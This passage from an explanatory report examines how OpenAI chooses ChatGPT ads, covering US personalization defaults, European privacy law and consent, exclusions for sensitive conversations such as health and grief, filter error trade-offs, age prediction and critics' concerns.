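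If the user turns off only "Past chats and memory", OpenAI says it won't use last week's chat. But the click on the mediation ad is part of the user's ad history, and it may also have produced a topic such as "legal services". An ad for a family lawyer could then appear beside the question about flats without the system consulting the divorce conversation. To prevent that, the user would have to delete the ads data or also turn off "Personalize ads".

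With "Personalize ads" off, OpenAI should choose the ad from today's chat alone. That chat is already fairly revealing, since a two-bedroom flat near a primary school suggests a small family is moving. It would reveal far more if the user had asked about flats in last week's thread, because the divorce would then be part of the current chat and neither switch would exclude it. OpenAI promises not to use "other chat threads", but a single thread can last for months. Starting a new chat for a new subject gives better protection here than the settings do.

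ChatGPT's own replies are harder to classify, because they can bring a remembered fact into the current chat, as with the corn tortillas. Here ChatGPT might suggest a sofa bed "for the weeks when the children are with you". OpenAI lists personalized replies only among the signals it uses when ad personalization is on, which suggests that it doesn't use them otherwise. But it also says that with personalization off, ads depend on "the context of your current chat thread", and it doesn't describe any way of removing the personal parts of a reply from that context. It is also unclear whether a remembered fact in a reply can affect ads when a user has turned off only "Past chats and memory", because OpenAI then allows the use of personalized replies but not of the memories that shaped them.

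The user could have avoided most of these complications by discussing the divorce in a Temporary Chat. Using one only today would prevent an ad today, but last week's conversation could still be used to choose ads in later chats. With the ad-free option on, OpenAI shows no ads, but the user's chats still go into the history. If the user later turns ads back on to get more messages, OpenAI's description does not rule out using chats from the ad-free months to choose ads.

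### How long a signal lasts, and which memories OpenAI leaves out

OpenAI gives no expiry date for most of these signals. It says that it may use "recent chats" to select an ad, but not whether "recent" means days or months, or when an old topic drops out of the profile. The US privacy policy gives only a general rule that OpenAI keeps personal data for as long as it needs it for its services or other legitimate business purposes. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* points out that the policy also doesn't describe specific signals for ad personalization beyond the current topic, past chats, memory and earlier ad interactions. The user who is getting divorced might find ads for small flats useful this month but unwelcome in two years.

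It is also unclear how OpenAI filters sensitive memories. Its rule against ads near sensitive topics would allow an ad beside a harmless question about flats, but doesn't cover whether a memory of depression after the divorce may help choose that ad. OpenAI confirms that memory can include sensitive information a user shares. In the part of its policy on US state laws, it says it doesn't "process sensitive data for the purpose of inferring characteristics about you". Read generously, this would stop the ad system from using the memory of depression to classify the user. But OpenAI doesn't define sensitive data there or connect the sentence to ads, and a divorce might not count as sensitive.

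Inferences pose another problem. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) distinguishes memories, which hold what the user has shared, from inferences, which go beyond what the user stated. Our user might mention a solicitor, a half-empty house and alternate weekends without ever typing the word "divorce". A list of saved memories would then have no "divorce" entry to delete. The Topics page might show the inference if the ad system records it as a topic. The inference would be less likely to appear there if a language model only used the hints to judge which ads were relevant.

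### Whether a default can count as consent

The main objection to the American default concerns old chats. Before February 2026, people who wrote to ChatGPT about a marriage or a debt did so when it had no ads. OpenAI then introduced ads with personalization on, so it could use those conversations for ads unless each user found the switch and turned it off. OpenAI writes that it could use past chats for ads "starting in February 2026", which is when the use began, and it doesn't exclude chats written earlier. *OpenAI’s Privacy Policy and Ads Principles seem at odds*, an article reposted by Infinity Compliance, pointed out the default as soon as the principles came out, reasoning that a right to turn personalization off means that it starts on.

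*FORGETMENOT* helps to explain why earlier use of ChatGPT is poor evidence of consent. It accepts that some people share personal details because they want a personalized assistant, but others do it by accident or because they need help with an immediate task, such as understanding a solicitor's letter. Even people who deliberately turned memory on agreed to better answers, not to better-targeted ads, which serve other people's interests.

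This objection is strongest if users don't know what happens to their chats, and some evidence suggests that many don't. Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, interviewed 18 people who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Participants were often unsure or mistaken about how the companies collect, share and delete data. Many had disclosed sensitive details, and few took any precautions beyond sharing less or deleting data. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of June 2026, 53% of people didn't know, or weren't sure, that AI companies use conversations for training. A third of all users said they tell chatbots things they keep from other people. DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy, so it has an interest in such results. The interviews are too few to yield percentages, and neither study covered ChatGPT's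 ad settings, so we still don't know how many Americans are aware of the switch.

People also regard chats as fairly private. Participants in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) rated chat data as more sensitive than the contents of emails, social media posts, or religious and political views, though less sensitive than text messages and phone calls. In April 2025, before any ads had appeared in ChatGPT, *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) surveyed 48 people about ads in chatbots' responses. While 56.3% expected them within a year, only 4.2% found them acceptable. Even those who expected ads may not have expected last year's conversations to help choose them.

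OpenAI replies that users have control and get better ads. It promises "clear in-product information" to people who are eligible for ads, and lets them turn off personalization, delete their ads data or opt out of ads at no charge. In February OpenAI argued that ads in a conversation can be "more relevant and useful" because they fit what a person is trying to do. In March it reported that ads had no impact on its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed them. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* gives the company some support. Forrester polled 409 adults in the United States, Britain and Canada around the time of the launch, and concluded that the vast majority would accept some ads in return for a free service. Their attitudes depended partly on how sensitive they were about privacy, and the poll was not weighted to represent those countries.

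The controls are real, and the separate switch for past chats is more than many advertising companies offer. But OpenAI's March figures don't refute the objection. People may leave an ad alone because it is easy to ignore, and trust ChatGPT because they don't know that an old chat influenced the ad. A better measure would compare how many people keep personalization on when it is the default with how many turn it on when OpenAI asks first. OpenAI has used both approaches, so it may be able to make that comparison. A large gap would suggest that much of the ad personalization in the US depends on people never opening the settings.

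How much past chats improve an ad's relevance also depends on the request. When someone asks for a two-bedroom flat near a school, the current chat already contains most of what an advertiser of flats could want, so using last week's chat about a divorce would add a lot of private information and make the ad only slightly more relevant. Past chats would help more with a vague question, such as what to do at the weekend, where knowing that the person likes climbing could make the ad useful instead of random. This is a reason to offer personalization, but a weaker reason to turn it on without asking, and a weaker one still to include conversations from before February, which OpenAI could have left out.

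Surveys suggest that many people would use the controls if they thought about them. In a 2026 survey by Zappi, a market research company, 52% said that ads would change how they use an assistant's memory and personalization. That included 27% who would be less willing to use personalization at all, and 25% who would keep memory but opt out of ad targeting. OpenAI's "Past chats and memory" switch gives the second group almost exactly that choice, if they find it. The real share among ordinary users is probably lower, because respondents were only stating their intentions and Zappi's marketing chief described them as setting norms for the mainstream. Compare the Cloud's *Inside the AI ad economy* cites a survey for Adblock Plus, which makes ad-blocking software, in which 72% of US adults said they worry that companies will use their private AI conversations to target ads.

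### How Meta uses AI chats

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says it may use people's interactions with its AI to personalize content and ads across its platforms. Qiu and Mei (2026), who compared the companies' official statements as of May 2026 in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, found no official mention of paid placements inside Meta AI's answers. A user who told Meta AI about a divorce might therefore see no ad in that chat but later see one for flats on Instagram. OpenAI, by contrast, shows its ads in ChatGPT and says the information it uses to choose them stays there.

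The two companies also differ in what users can refuse. Meta has prevented Meta AI users from opting out of this use of their chats, according to *I'm one of America's top pollsters and I've got a warning* (Johnson, 2026), so they can avoid it only by not chatting with Meta AI. ChatGPT users can stop past chats from influencing ads with one switch, and can get rid of the ads without paying. Microsoft says that ads in its Copilot assistant depend on the whole conversation within a session, which resembles ChatGPT with personalization off.

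## Europe: ads without past chats

When OpenAI brought ads to 31 European countries on 24 August 2026, it left out ad personalization in the European Economic Area (the 27 EU members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and Switzerland. People there got roughly the version Americans get when they turn personalization off. OpenAI's *Creating campaigns for ChatGPT Ads* also tells advertisers to avoid custom audiences, the lists of people they upload, in campaigns for these countries "while ads personalization is unavailable there".

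If the user who is getting divorced and looking for a flat lives in Hamburg, last week's chat about the divorce and the click on an ad for mediation shouldn't affect today's ad. OpenAI's software has to choose the ad based on the question about flats and a few facts about the user's location, the time and the device.

### What OpenAI uses to choose ads in Europe

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) sets out which data OpenAI uses for each purpose, and the legal ground on which it relies.

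| Purpose | Data | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized ads | Account information, user content including past chats, usage data including ad history, device information | Consent |
| Generic ads | Context of the current chat, location, time of day, device type | Legitimate interests |
| Reports to advertisers | Usage data including ad history | Legitimate interests |

OpenAI calls the data behind generic ads "limited information" but introduces its examples with "e.g.", so the list may not be complete. One example is location, which OpenAI limits to a general area on its help page but not in this list. Elsewhere in the policy, location can mean the area suggested by an internet address or, if a user chooses to provide it, a more precise position from a phone's GPS. OpenAI probably means the general area here, but doesn't specify.

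OpenAI records which ads Free and Go users view or engage with, even if they see only generic ads. It uses this history to produce totals for advertisers and to improve the quality of its ads, but not to choose a user's ads unless they consent to personalization. If they consent later, nothing in the policy prevents OpenAI from using ads they saw, or chats they had, before they agreed.

OpenAI says its option without personalization neither creates nor uses user profiles, according to *DatenschutzWoche vom 05. Oktober 2026*, the newsletter of the German data protection foundation Stiftung Datenschutz. Generic ads could still reflect a remembered fact if ChatGPT repeats it in the current chat.

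### The August notice

OpenAI had been preparing for European ads since at least June. Its 4 June policy already allowed it to use data from Free and Go users to personalize ads, but gave no date, according to Digiday's *OpenAI builds offerings on consent as it expands ChatGPT ads to Europe*. OpenAI posted the new policy on 14 August, ten days before the launch. PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads* reported that OpenAI also emailed users.

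The opt-in notice that Pogorelec described matches the terms of OpenAI's new policy for people in the EEA, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Users who opt in can withdraw their consent at any time.

Several European news reports took this to mean that users would have to agree to personalization on launch day. Notebookcheck pointed out that users in the EEA and Switzerland had nothing to agree to yet. The policy set out terms for a product that OpenAI had not introduced there.

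British users, by contrast, can apparently get personalized ads if they consent. They come under the same policy, so OpenAI needs that consent, but its help page doesn't list the UK among the places without personalized ads, and its advice against custom audiences doesn't mention the UK.

In early October, Stiftung Datenschutz reported that OpenAI planned to introduce personalized ads in the EU soon. In late October, OpenAI's help page still listed the EEA and Switzerland as exceptions. It is unclear whether this had changed by December.

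### Consent and legitimate interests

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a company to have a legal basis for anything it does with personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Conversations in a logged-in ChatGPT account are personal data, and analysing them with software counts as processing even if no human reads them.

Consent under the GDPR must be informed, specific, freely given and expressed through a clear action. Someone who never opens the settings hasn't taken such an action, so OpenAI couldn't treat its American default, which has personalization on, as consent in the EU.

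Clara Westbrook, head of data privacy at the British law firm Arbor Law, doubted that users would have a free choice about ads. She told Digiday that people might feel pressured to buy a more expensive plan to avoid them. OpenAI partly addresses this concern by offering a free but more limited option without ads. Users who refuse only personalization give up much less, because they keep the ordinary free plan and see generic ads. In 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, recommended that large platforms consider offering a free alternative of this kind.

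For generic ads, OpenAI relies on legitimate interests instead of consent. A company that does so must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the interests and rights of the people whose data it uses don't outweigh its own. OpenAI cites its interests in making "powerful and safe AI accessible to everyone" and in helping advertisers reach people who might want their products. The first depends on ads paying for free access, so it is a financial interest, which can still be legitimate.

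This argument failed for Meta. Meta first claimed that personalized ads were part of its contract with users, and in January 2023 regulators fined it €390 million. It then switched to legitimate interests. In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that users of a free social network couldn't reasonably expect the company to use their data for personalized ads without their consent. Regulators banned the practice across the EEA that October, and Meta began asking users for consent.

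OpenAI can argue that generic ads are much less intrusive. Meta drew on people's activity across its own services and other websites, while OpenAI says it uses one conversation and a few basic facts. A user who asks for a flat might also expect an ad for flats more than one based on last month's browsing. But a conversation can contain more private information than months of clicks, and OpenAI might be able to choose an acceptable ad from a broad label such as "housing". If it could, a regulator might ask why it needs the rest of the chat. The law on generic ads is much less settled than the law on personalized ads.

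### Sensitive data in the current chat

Article 9 of the GDPR bars companies from using special categories of data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Legitimate interests are not an exception. The special categories include data about health, political opinions, religious beliefs, sex life and sexual orientation. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that they also include data that reveals such information indirectly, as a partner's name can reveal sexual orientation.

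This creates a problem for generic ads. Someone who asks for a ground-floor hotel room because of a bad hip is mainly asking about travel, so OpenAI may allow an ad in that chat. But the request also contains health information. If the software uses that information to choose an ad for a hotel with step-free access, OpenAI would seem to need explicit consent, which it doesn't ask for with generic ads.

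A German court recently considered a similar question in a case that the consumer federation vzbv brought against Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat, over its chatbot My AI. The court found that My AI is based on ChatGPT, according to Pfitzer (2026) in *Sensible Daten im KI-Chatbot*. Before first using My AI, people had to tap "Okay" on a notice saying that Snapchat could use what they provided to personalize their experience, including ads.

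On 17 September 2026 the Cologne Regional Court ruled that Snap needed explicit consent to process sensitive data, even when users volunteered it without being asked. Föhlisch reports in *LG Köln* that the court also reaffirmed that pre-ticked boxes don't count as consent. The ruling doesn't bind OpenAI, but it weakens one defence OpenAI might otherwise use, that it never asked users to disclose health problems such as a bad hip.

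OpenAI's rule against ads near sensitive topics only partly solves the problem, because the software has to analyse a chat about depression to recognise that no ad should appear there. OpenAI could reasonably argue that this check protects the user. A critic could reply that the check is part of running an ad business, so it needs the same legal basis as the ads. Who is right may depend on whether OpenAI keeps the result of the check or uses it for anything else.

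### The ePrivacy Directive and the Digital Services Act

The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires a service to get consent before it stores or reads information on a user's device, even if that information isn't personal data. The exception is when this is strictly necessary to provide what the user asked for. The rule clearly covers advertising cookies, but probably not the text of a chat, because the user sends that to OpenAI.

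Other signals are harder to classify. A browser sends the device type automatically, so it is debatable whether OpenAI is reading it from the device. The European Data Protection Board's 2024 guidelines interpret such access broadly and include some tracking links. Under that interpretation, the rule could also cover the token OpenAI puts in an ad's link to connect a visit with the ad.

Article 26 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to show ads based on profiling that uses the GDPR's special categories of data, even if the user has agreed to personalization. If the article applies to ChatGPT, OpenAI couldn't use a memory of someone's depression to profile them for ads. Platforms must also tell users the main reasons they were shown an ad.

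Whether Article 26 applies to ChatGPT is disputable. The article covers online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store information and spread it to the public at a user's request, and a private conversation with ChatGPT doesn't fit that definition well. OpenAI's policy mentions services where people can post and comment. These look more like platforms, but that doesn't necessarily mean the Act treats every ChatGPT conversation as part of one. The Act has a separate category for search engines, so classifying ChatGPT's search function as one wouldn't by itself bring it under Article 26.

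Even if ChatGPT were a platform, lawyers could disagree about whether generic ads involve profiling, which means using software to evaluate something about a person, such as their health or interests. The legal definition doesn't require a stored profile, so OpenAI's assurance that it neither creates nor uses profiles for generic ads may not settle whether it profiles someone within a single chat.

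### What regulators have said

LfD Niedersachsen (2026), the data protection authority of the German state of Lower Saxony, warned the public on 1 October about the privacy risks of personalized ads in AI chatbots. Hamburg's authority published a similar warning with advice at about the same time, and neither ruled that OpenAI had broken the law. Stiftung Datenschutz, which reported on both, said OpenAI planned to build "personality profiles" from past and current chats, device information and usage data, and that the option without personalization still uses the current chat.

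Ireland's Data Protection Commission would normally lead a formal GDPR investigation covering the whole EEA, because an Irish subsidiary of OpenAI is responsible for users' data there. Campaign groups can bring complaints. The Austrian group noyb, whose complaints led to Meta's €390 million fine, complained about OpenAI in 2024 and 2025 over false statements ChatGPT had made about real people.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces the UK's own version of the GDPR. When ads reached the UK, The Keyword noted that the ICO's view of using past chats and memory to choose ads was still untested. But in 2025 the ICO supported a British campaigner, Tanya O'Carroll, in a case against Meta, on the grounds that targeted online ads are direct marketing, which people have a right to object to. OpenAI lists the same right in its European policy. It is uncertain whether an ad chosen only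 from the current chat would count as direct marketing.

Digiday concluded that the GDPR had "mostly forced" OpenAI's hand on consent. OpenAI declined to comment for that article, and gave no legal reason when it announced the European launch. The law doesn't fully explain the delay, since OpenAI could have asked for consent on the first day. It also doesn't explain why the exception leaves out the UK, where the rules on consent are much the same. The exception covers the same places as OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for users' data in the EEA and Switzerland. An American company is responsible for everyone else's data, including that of people in the UK. This division may help explain the exception, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed it.

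### Selling ads on the current chat alone

OpenAI considered ads without personalization worth selling in Europe and opened self-service buying there a week after the launch. It could sell these ads because someone who asks for a two-bedroom flat in Hamburg has already told the ad system what they want and roughly where.

It is harder to tell how much money OpenAI gives up. The $1 billion annual rate OpenAI reported in August is global and includes countries with personalized ads. OpenAI's plan to offer personalized ads in the EU suggests it expects them to earn more. A fair test would compare revenue per user in the same European country before and after personalization begins, separating users who agreed to it from those who refused.

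The European version doesn't use past conversations to choose ads, but OpenAI can still read just as much of the current one. If the person looking for a hotel for a sister's funeral were writing from Dublin, the ad system could still process every detail in that chat. Under the GDPR, this is processing of personal data, so OpenAI needs a legal basis for it even if no advertiser sees the conversation.

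## Conversations about health and politics

The hotel request from Dublin might carry no ad, because the user is travelling to a sister's funeral and the 20 November version of OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) lists grief among the situations in which OpenAI doesn't place ads. But OpenAI adds that "a passing reference alone" doesn't necessarily rule out ads. Someone who mentions the funeral once and then asks about prices and ground-floor rooms is mostly discussing hotels. OpenAI's software has to judge whether a conversation is about grief or only mentions it, and the promise to keep ads away from sensitive topics depends on many such judgements.

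### What OpenAI counts as sensitive

OpenAI keeps ads out of what it calls "sensitive user contexts", where an ad could feel intrusive to someone at a difficult moment. It gives three kinds of example:

- Emotional dependence: an unhealthy reliance on ChatGPT, such as an exclusive attachment to it or using it in place of human support.
- Mental and personal health: a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend, or significant mental distress in a specific person.
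- Personal vulnerability: for example grief, loneliness, relationship distress, coercion, housing instability, urgent legal jeopardy or serious financial hardship.

The imagined user who told ChatGPT about getting divorced, selling a house and being short of money could fall under the third heading, so perhaps the ad for a mediation service shouldn't have appeared.

OpenAI also keeps ads out of "brand-unsafe contexts", meaning conversations that advertisers wouldn't want their ads to appear beside. Its 19 examples include hacking, terrorism, profanity, gambling and politics, so the exclusion of politics seems to be at least partly for the advertisers' benefit. The politics entry covers political "advocacy, persuasion, campaigning, or mobilization", and a separate entry covers contentious social issues. Someone who asks for help making up with their brother after an argument about an election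 may reveal their politics without campaigning for anyone. European law treats political opinions as specially protected data, but it isn't clear that OpenAI's exclusion would apply to this chat.

The health category is also vague, because OpenAI doesn't explain which conditions are "sensitive". The term presumably covers HIV but not a cold, and it's unclear whether it covers the bad hip of the person booking the hotel.

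Emotional dependence poses a different problem because it usually develops over weeks, so a single chat with a dependent user may look much like anyone else's. To recognise dependence reliably, the software would probably have to compare conversations over time, and so analyse more of a person's history than it needs to choose an ad from the current chat. OpenAI doesn't say whether its software does this.

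### Who may buy ads

OpenAI has separate rules on which advertisers it accepts. A dentist may be an approved advertiser, but the dentist's ad still shouldn't appear in a conversation about a user's mouth cancer. As of November, the two sets of rules were roughly as follows.

| Subject | Conversations closed to ads | Who may advertise |
|---|---|---|
| Health | A sensitive condition, or significant mental distress | Approved US advertisers in nine categories, such as dental services, health insurance and medical tests; generally nobody elsewhere |
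| Money | Serious financial hardship | Approved US advertisers in ten categories, such as credit cards, mortgages and personal loans; elsewhere only with OpenAI's approval |
| Law | Urgent legal jeopardy | Licensed professionals in the US; nobody elsewhere |
| Politics | Advocacy, persuasion, campaigning or mobilization | Nobody |

OpenAI first published its ad policies in March 2026 and loosened them in April. Until then, it had blocked ads by default in conversations involving medical, legal or financial advice. It now allows ads in these conversations unless they are sensitive or fall under another exclusion. According to Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*, which compared saved versions of the policy page, OpenAI also added wording that let it approve advertisers in finance, healthcare and law case by case. In May, it opened the ad programme more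 widely to financial brands.

OpenAI also tightened one rule. Marketing Brew found that OpenAI had added "personal health conversations" to the page's list of sensitive contexts since an earlier version.

By mid-August, Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* had reported four changes to the rules since March. Not all of them let in new advertisers. The May update mainly explained how OpenAI reviews ads, and the July update listed the eligible health and finance categories by market. The fourth, on 10 August, covered housing and jobs. A property website may advertise itself, but an ad can't promote a particular flat.

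OpenAI's rules on ads for legal services were still inconsistent at that point. Search Engine Journal noticed that a summary on OpenAI's page suggested lawyers could apply for approval, while the detailed rule barred them. Later in August, OpenAI began allowing ads from licensed lawyers in the US, including those who handle immigration and personal injury cases. An immigration lawyer's ad could now appear below a general question about how long a work visa takes, but it shouldn't appear if the user writes that their own visa has expired and the authorities have sent a letter.

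OpenAI has consistently banned political ads from ChatGPT. It repeated the ban on its October help page, and its November policy also bans ads from government bodies, including public service announcements.

OpenAI's February launch announcement does not reflect these changes. Search Engine Journal pointed out that OpenAI had updated the post three times by August but left in its promise to keep ads away from "sensitive or regulated topics". Medicine, law and finance are regulated topics by any ordinary reading, and ads can now appear beside some conversations about all three. OpenAI limited the promise to its test, so it hasn't necessarily broken it. But a user who relies on the post would expect more protection than OpenAI now offers.

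### Why sensitive chats are hard to recognise

People often mention their health while asking about something else. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) used a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to examine 179,057 ChatGPT conversations and found explicit personal health information in 21.31% of them. The most common kind was background detail about the person, and only 16.02% of the disclosures described acute problems such as pain or a rash. In a smaller group, 3.62%, users revealed highly sensitive matters such as clinical histories, stigmatized conditions or the hospital they attended.

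These figures depend on the study's broad definition of health information and on a classifier that surely makes some mistakes. Still, they help explain why OpenAI doesn't exclude every conversation that touches on health. If it did, it might lose about a fifth of the places where it could show ads, many of them in chats where health was incidental. But allowing passing references means the software has to judge how much each one matters.

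The software can mistake a harmless chat for a sensitive one and withhold an ad (a false positive), or miss a sensitive chat and allow an ad (a false negative). Three short prompts illustrate how different the consequences of these errors can be.

*Tracking Conversations* (Wang, 2026) uses "pregnancy test near me" as an example of a sensitive prompt because it combines health information with a request that implies a location. It also looks like a shopping query, and a pharmacy's ad could be useful. The user might be hoping for a baby, or might be a frightened student in a state that bans abortion. Interviewees in Kaleva and colleagues' study were generally willing to share reproductive health information with chatbots in return for useful answers, but abortion was an exception. If ChatGPT withholds ads because it wrongly classifies the prompt as sensitive, the user loses very little, because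 ChatGPT can still suggest pharmacies in its answer. If it fails to recognize a sensitive prompt, an ad for pregnancy tests could appear on a screen that a parent or partner might see.

A user might ask ChatGPT for "low-sugar dinners for my dad, who has to check his feet every night now." The user doesn't name an illness, though a doctor would probably think of diabetes, which can damage the feet. OpenAI's policy covers a relative's condition if it is sensitive, but OpenAI spokesperson Taya Christianson told Marketing Brew that general queries about diet or exercise may be suitable for ads. Wrongly showing or withholding an ad here would be a fairly mild mistake, since the worst likely result is an ad for a low-sugar meal kit. But to apply the rule properly, OpenAI's software would have to infer that a man who may never have used ChatGPT has a medical condition.

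A user who asks ChatGPT "Can I pause my car insurance for two months and keep the car?" may be going abroad or may have run out of money. If the next message is "It's that or the rent", the conversation is now about financial hardship and perhaps housing, but an ad may already have appeared below the first answer. OpenAI doesn't accept ads for debt settlement or debt assistance, but it may approve lenders that offer personal loans in the US. If the system fails to detect hardship, it could therefore show a loan ad to someone who can't afford to repay the loan. A traveller wrongly flagged as being in hardship would miss an ad for insurance.

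In all three cases, a false negative mostly harms the user, while a false positive mostly harms OpenAI and its advertisers. OpenAI can reduce one kind of mistake by accepting more of the other. Suppose 362 of 10,000 conversations are highly sensitive, the same share as in the study above. The filters below are hypothetical.

| Filter | Sensitive chats it catches | Harmless chats it blocks | Sensitive chats missed | Harmless chats lost |
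|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 5% | 18 | 482 |
| Loose | 85% | 2% | 54 | 193 |

The loose filter would let OpenAI sell ads in 289 more harmless chats than the strict one, but it would also triple the number of sensitive chats open to ads. Some of those sensitive chats would get no ad because they would attract no suitable advertiser. The strict filter blocks only 5% of harmless chats, but harmless chats are so much more common than sensitive ones that they make up more than half of the chats it blocks.

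How strict the filter should be depends on how bad each mistake is. Microsoft's gate penalizes showing an unsuitable ad twice as much as missing a suitable one, so it requires a 60% chance that the ad is suitable. If an unsuitable ad is *k* times as bad as a missed one, the same scoring gives a threshold of (*k* + 1) ÷ (*k* + 3). For an ad beside a conversation about self-harm, *k* might reasonably be 20, which raises the threshold to about 91%. OpenAI could set different thresholds for different subjects, but it hasn't published any.

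### Evidence of misplaced ads

Outside studies have produced little evidence on how often ads appear in sensitive conversations. SE Ranking found ads on 28.69% of its healthcare prompts in ChatGPT, compared with 2.64% in Google's AI Mode. Search Engine Journal gives good reasons to doubt that this shows a failure of OpenAI's safeguards. SE Ranking's report doesn't include its list of commercial prompts, so readers can't check whether any described a person's own illness.

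The comparison with Google is also weak. SE Ranking tested AI Mode 23 days earlier with a different set of search terms, and its healthcare figure is based on only 91 ads.

SE Ranking found ads on 28.76% of the prompts in its News & Politics category, but this doesn't suggest that campaigns were buying ads. Many of these prompts asked about newspaper and newsletter subscriptions, and the leading advertiser was a direct mail company, which is consistent with the category's large share of off-topic ads.

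The academic audit published in August used 91 simulated accounts to find out who sees ads. Communicate Online's account of the audit includes no count of ads beside sensitive chats. Researchers might still be able to produce one by sorting the conversations around the audit's 3,602 ads by sensitivity.

OpenAI doesn't give an error rate in its policy either, though it acknowledges that "no review system is perfect." Before an ad can run, language models and other classifiers check the ad, its landing page and the advertiser, and staff review some of the harder cases. The final step is to check the conversation. After that, OpenAI relies on monitoring, quality evaluations and user reports to find mistakes, and it may pause an ad while it investigates a serious problem.

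Users are likely to leave many ads that wrongly appear in sensitive chats unreported. Someone who has just described a panic attack may not report an ad for a mattress, and may not know that OpenAI has a rule against it. OpenAI can more easily notice when it wrongly treats a chat as sensitive, because each such mistake reduces the number of ads it can sell. Unless OpenAI deliberately searches for sensitive chats it missed, it will probably learn more about the mistakes that cost it money than about the ones that upset users.

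### Ads and under-18s

OpenAI also has to classify users by age, since it shows no ads to under-18s. It uses the age on the account and, "where available", an age-prediction model based on signals such as patterns of use over time, how long the account has existed and what the person discusses.

None of these signals is conclusive. A teacher who plans lessons every evening might look like a pupil with homework. A 16-year-old who entered a false birth year, has had an account since 2023 and mostly asks about programming might look like an adult. A new account has little history, so the model presumably relies more on the age the user entered.

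OpenAI gives no error rate for age prediction on its help page. If the model mistakes the teacher for a minor, the teacher sees no ads, but a 16-year-old mistaken for an adult sees ads and presumably gets the adult settings, which in the United States seem to include personalization by default.

OpenAI's other rules would still protect that teenager to some extent. The software should keep ads out of a chat about self-harm whatever the user's age, and OpenAI doesn't accept ads for alcohol, vaping, gambling or dating apps. But it may accept ads for R-rated films and, from approved advertisers in the US, for credit cards and minimally invasive cosmetic procedures. It limits "mature-content ads" to eligible logged-in users, which doesn't help when the account has the wrong age.

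Age prediction also reduces adults' privacy, because OpenAI has to analyse their patterns of use and the topics they discuss to identify minors. Adults can turn off ad personalization, but OpenAI doesn't say that this affects age prediction.

### Whether the limits will last

Critics raised many of these problems before the first ad appeared. In *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026), Kathryn Backholer of Deakin University and Raffaele Ciriello of the University of Sydney argued that OpenAI's commitments were vague and easy to reinterpret. They objected that OpenAI had not explained what "sensitive" meant, how broadly it would define health or who would decide. They also doubted that a rule about sensitive topics would cover most of the moments when an ad could do harm. They suggested that a user who asks how to wind down after a stressful day might see an ad for alcohol delivery, and one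 who wants ideas for the weekend might see a gambling promotion.

OpenAI has since banned the kinds of ad in both examples. The pair wrote in January, before OpenAI had published any rules for advertisers, and said explicitly that they were imagining ads without restrictions. Their more lasting argument was that voluntary limits weaken once a company depends on advertising, as they believe happened with social media.

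The record since then gives them some support. OpenAI relaxed its rule on medical, legal and financial advice about two months after the first ads, and has since accepted more kinds of advertiser. Holly Dunn of the advertising agency Havas told Marketing Brew that the agency had been "pushing" OpenAI to accept pharmaceutical brands and thought it was only a matter of time. But so far OpenAI has been less willing to open the most personal conversations to advertisers. It has added personal health to its exclusions and kept political ads out, even as its advertising business has grown.

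The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), questioned whether a language model could pick out sensitive topics at all among "billions of highly personal questions". A model can recognise many of them, for example when a user describes a diagnosis and asks about treatment. Borderline prompts are harder, partly because people would disagree about them too. The center proposed that regulators require regular independent audits, which would help. Auditors could write pairs of prompts that ask for the same product, with and without a disclosed illness, and compare how often ads appear. If 3,000 sensitive prompts brought up no ads, while the harmless versions often did, the true failure rate for prompts of that kind would probably be below 0.1%.

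Nicole Gross of the National College of Ireland and Hannah van Kolfschooten of the University of Basel are more worried about what happens after the sensitive conversation. *Advertising to the distressed*, their post on a medical ethics blog, describes someone who discusses insomnia or anxiety and later sees ads for sleep supplements or expensive therapy apps, and someone who talks about body image and gets ads for weight-loss programmes or cosmetic procedures. The post doesn't document a case of either in ChatGPT. OpenAI bars ads for diet pills and for health products that "prey on body image, distress, or vulnerable conditions", but it may approve ads for supplements and some cosmetic procedures in the US. An approved clinic's ad could therefore comply with the rules on advertisers and still reach someone because of what they had confided.

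The Network Advertising Initiative (NAI), an American association of advertising technology companies, takes a more favourable view of OpenAI. In *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, NAI privacy counsel Jason Snyder calls the exclusion of sensitive topics and the decision not to share raw conversations with advertisers "constructive commitments". The NAI has an interest in the success of these ads, since its members Criteo, Kargo and Adobe all work with ChatGPT, which makes Snyder's reservations more telling. He wrote that terms in OpenAI's policy at the time, such as "emotionally reliant contexts" and "sensitive user journeys", needed clearer definitions, and that OpenAI should explain how it handles borderline cases and whether the exclusions will hold under commercial pressure.

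The November policy partly meets the first request. OpenAI replaced "sensitive user journeys" with recognisable situations such as grief and housing instability, and described emotional dependence in more detail. It still gives only general guidance on borderline cases. Besides the remark about passing references, OpenAI says that it considers whether a subject is central to the discussion, and that an educational or fictional framing doesn't automatically make a chat eligible for ads.

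Snyder also argues that users need to be able to trust that a sensitive exchange won't be used to choose ads later. He recommends that companies avoid turning such exchanges into lasting categories for targeting. Even the November version of OpenAI's placement policy doesn't address this, because it covers only the conversation in which an ad would appear.

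## What an advertiser learns from a click

OpenAI's placement rules protect a user only until they click an ad. The click takes them to the website of an advertiser that may already have their name, address and past orders. OpenAI has promised to give advertisers only totals, so the advertiser should learn from OpenAI how many people clicked, but nothing about what any one of them told ChatGPT.

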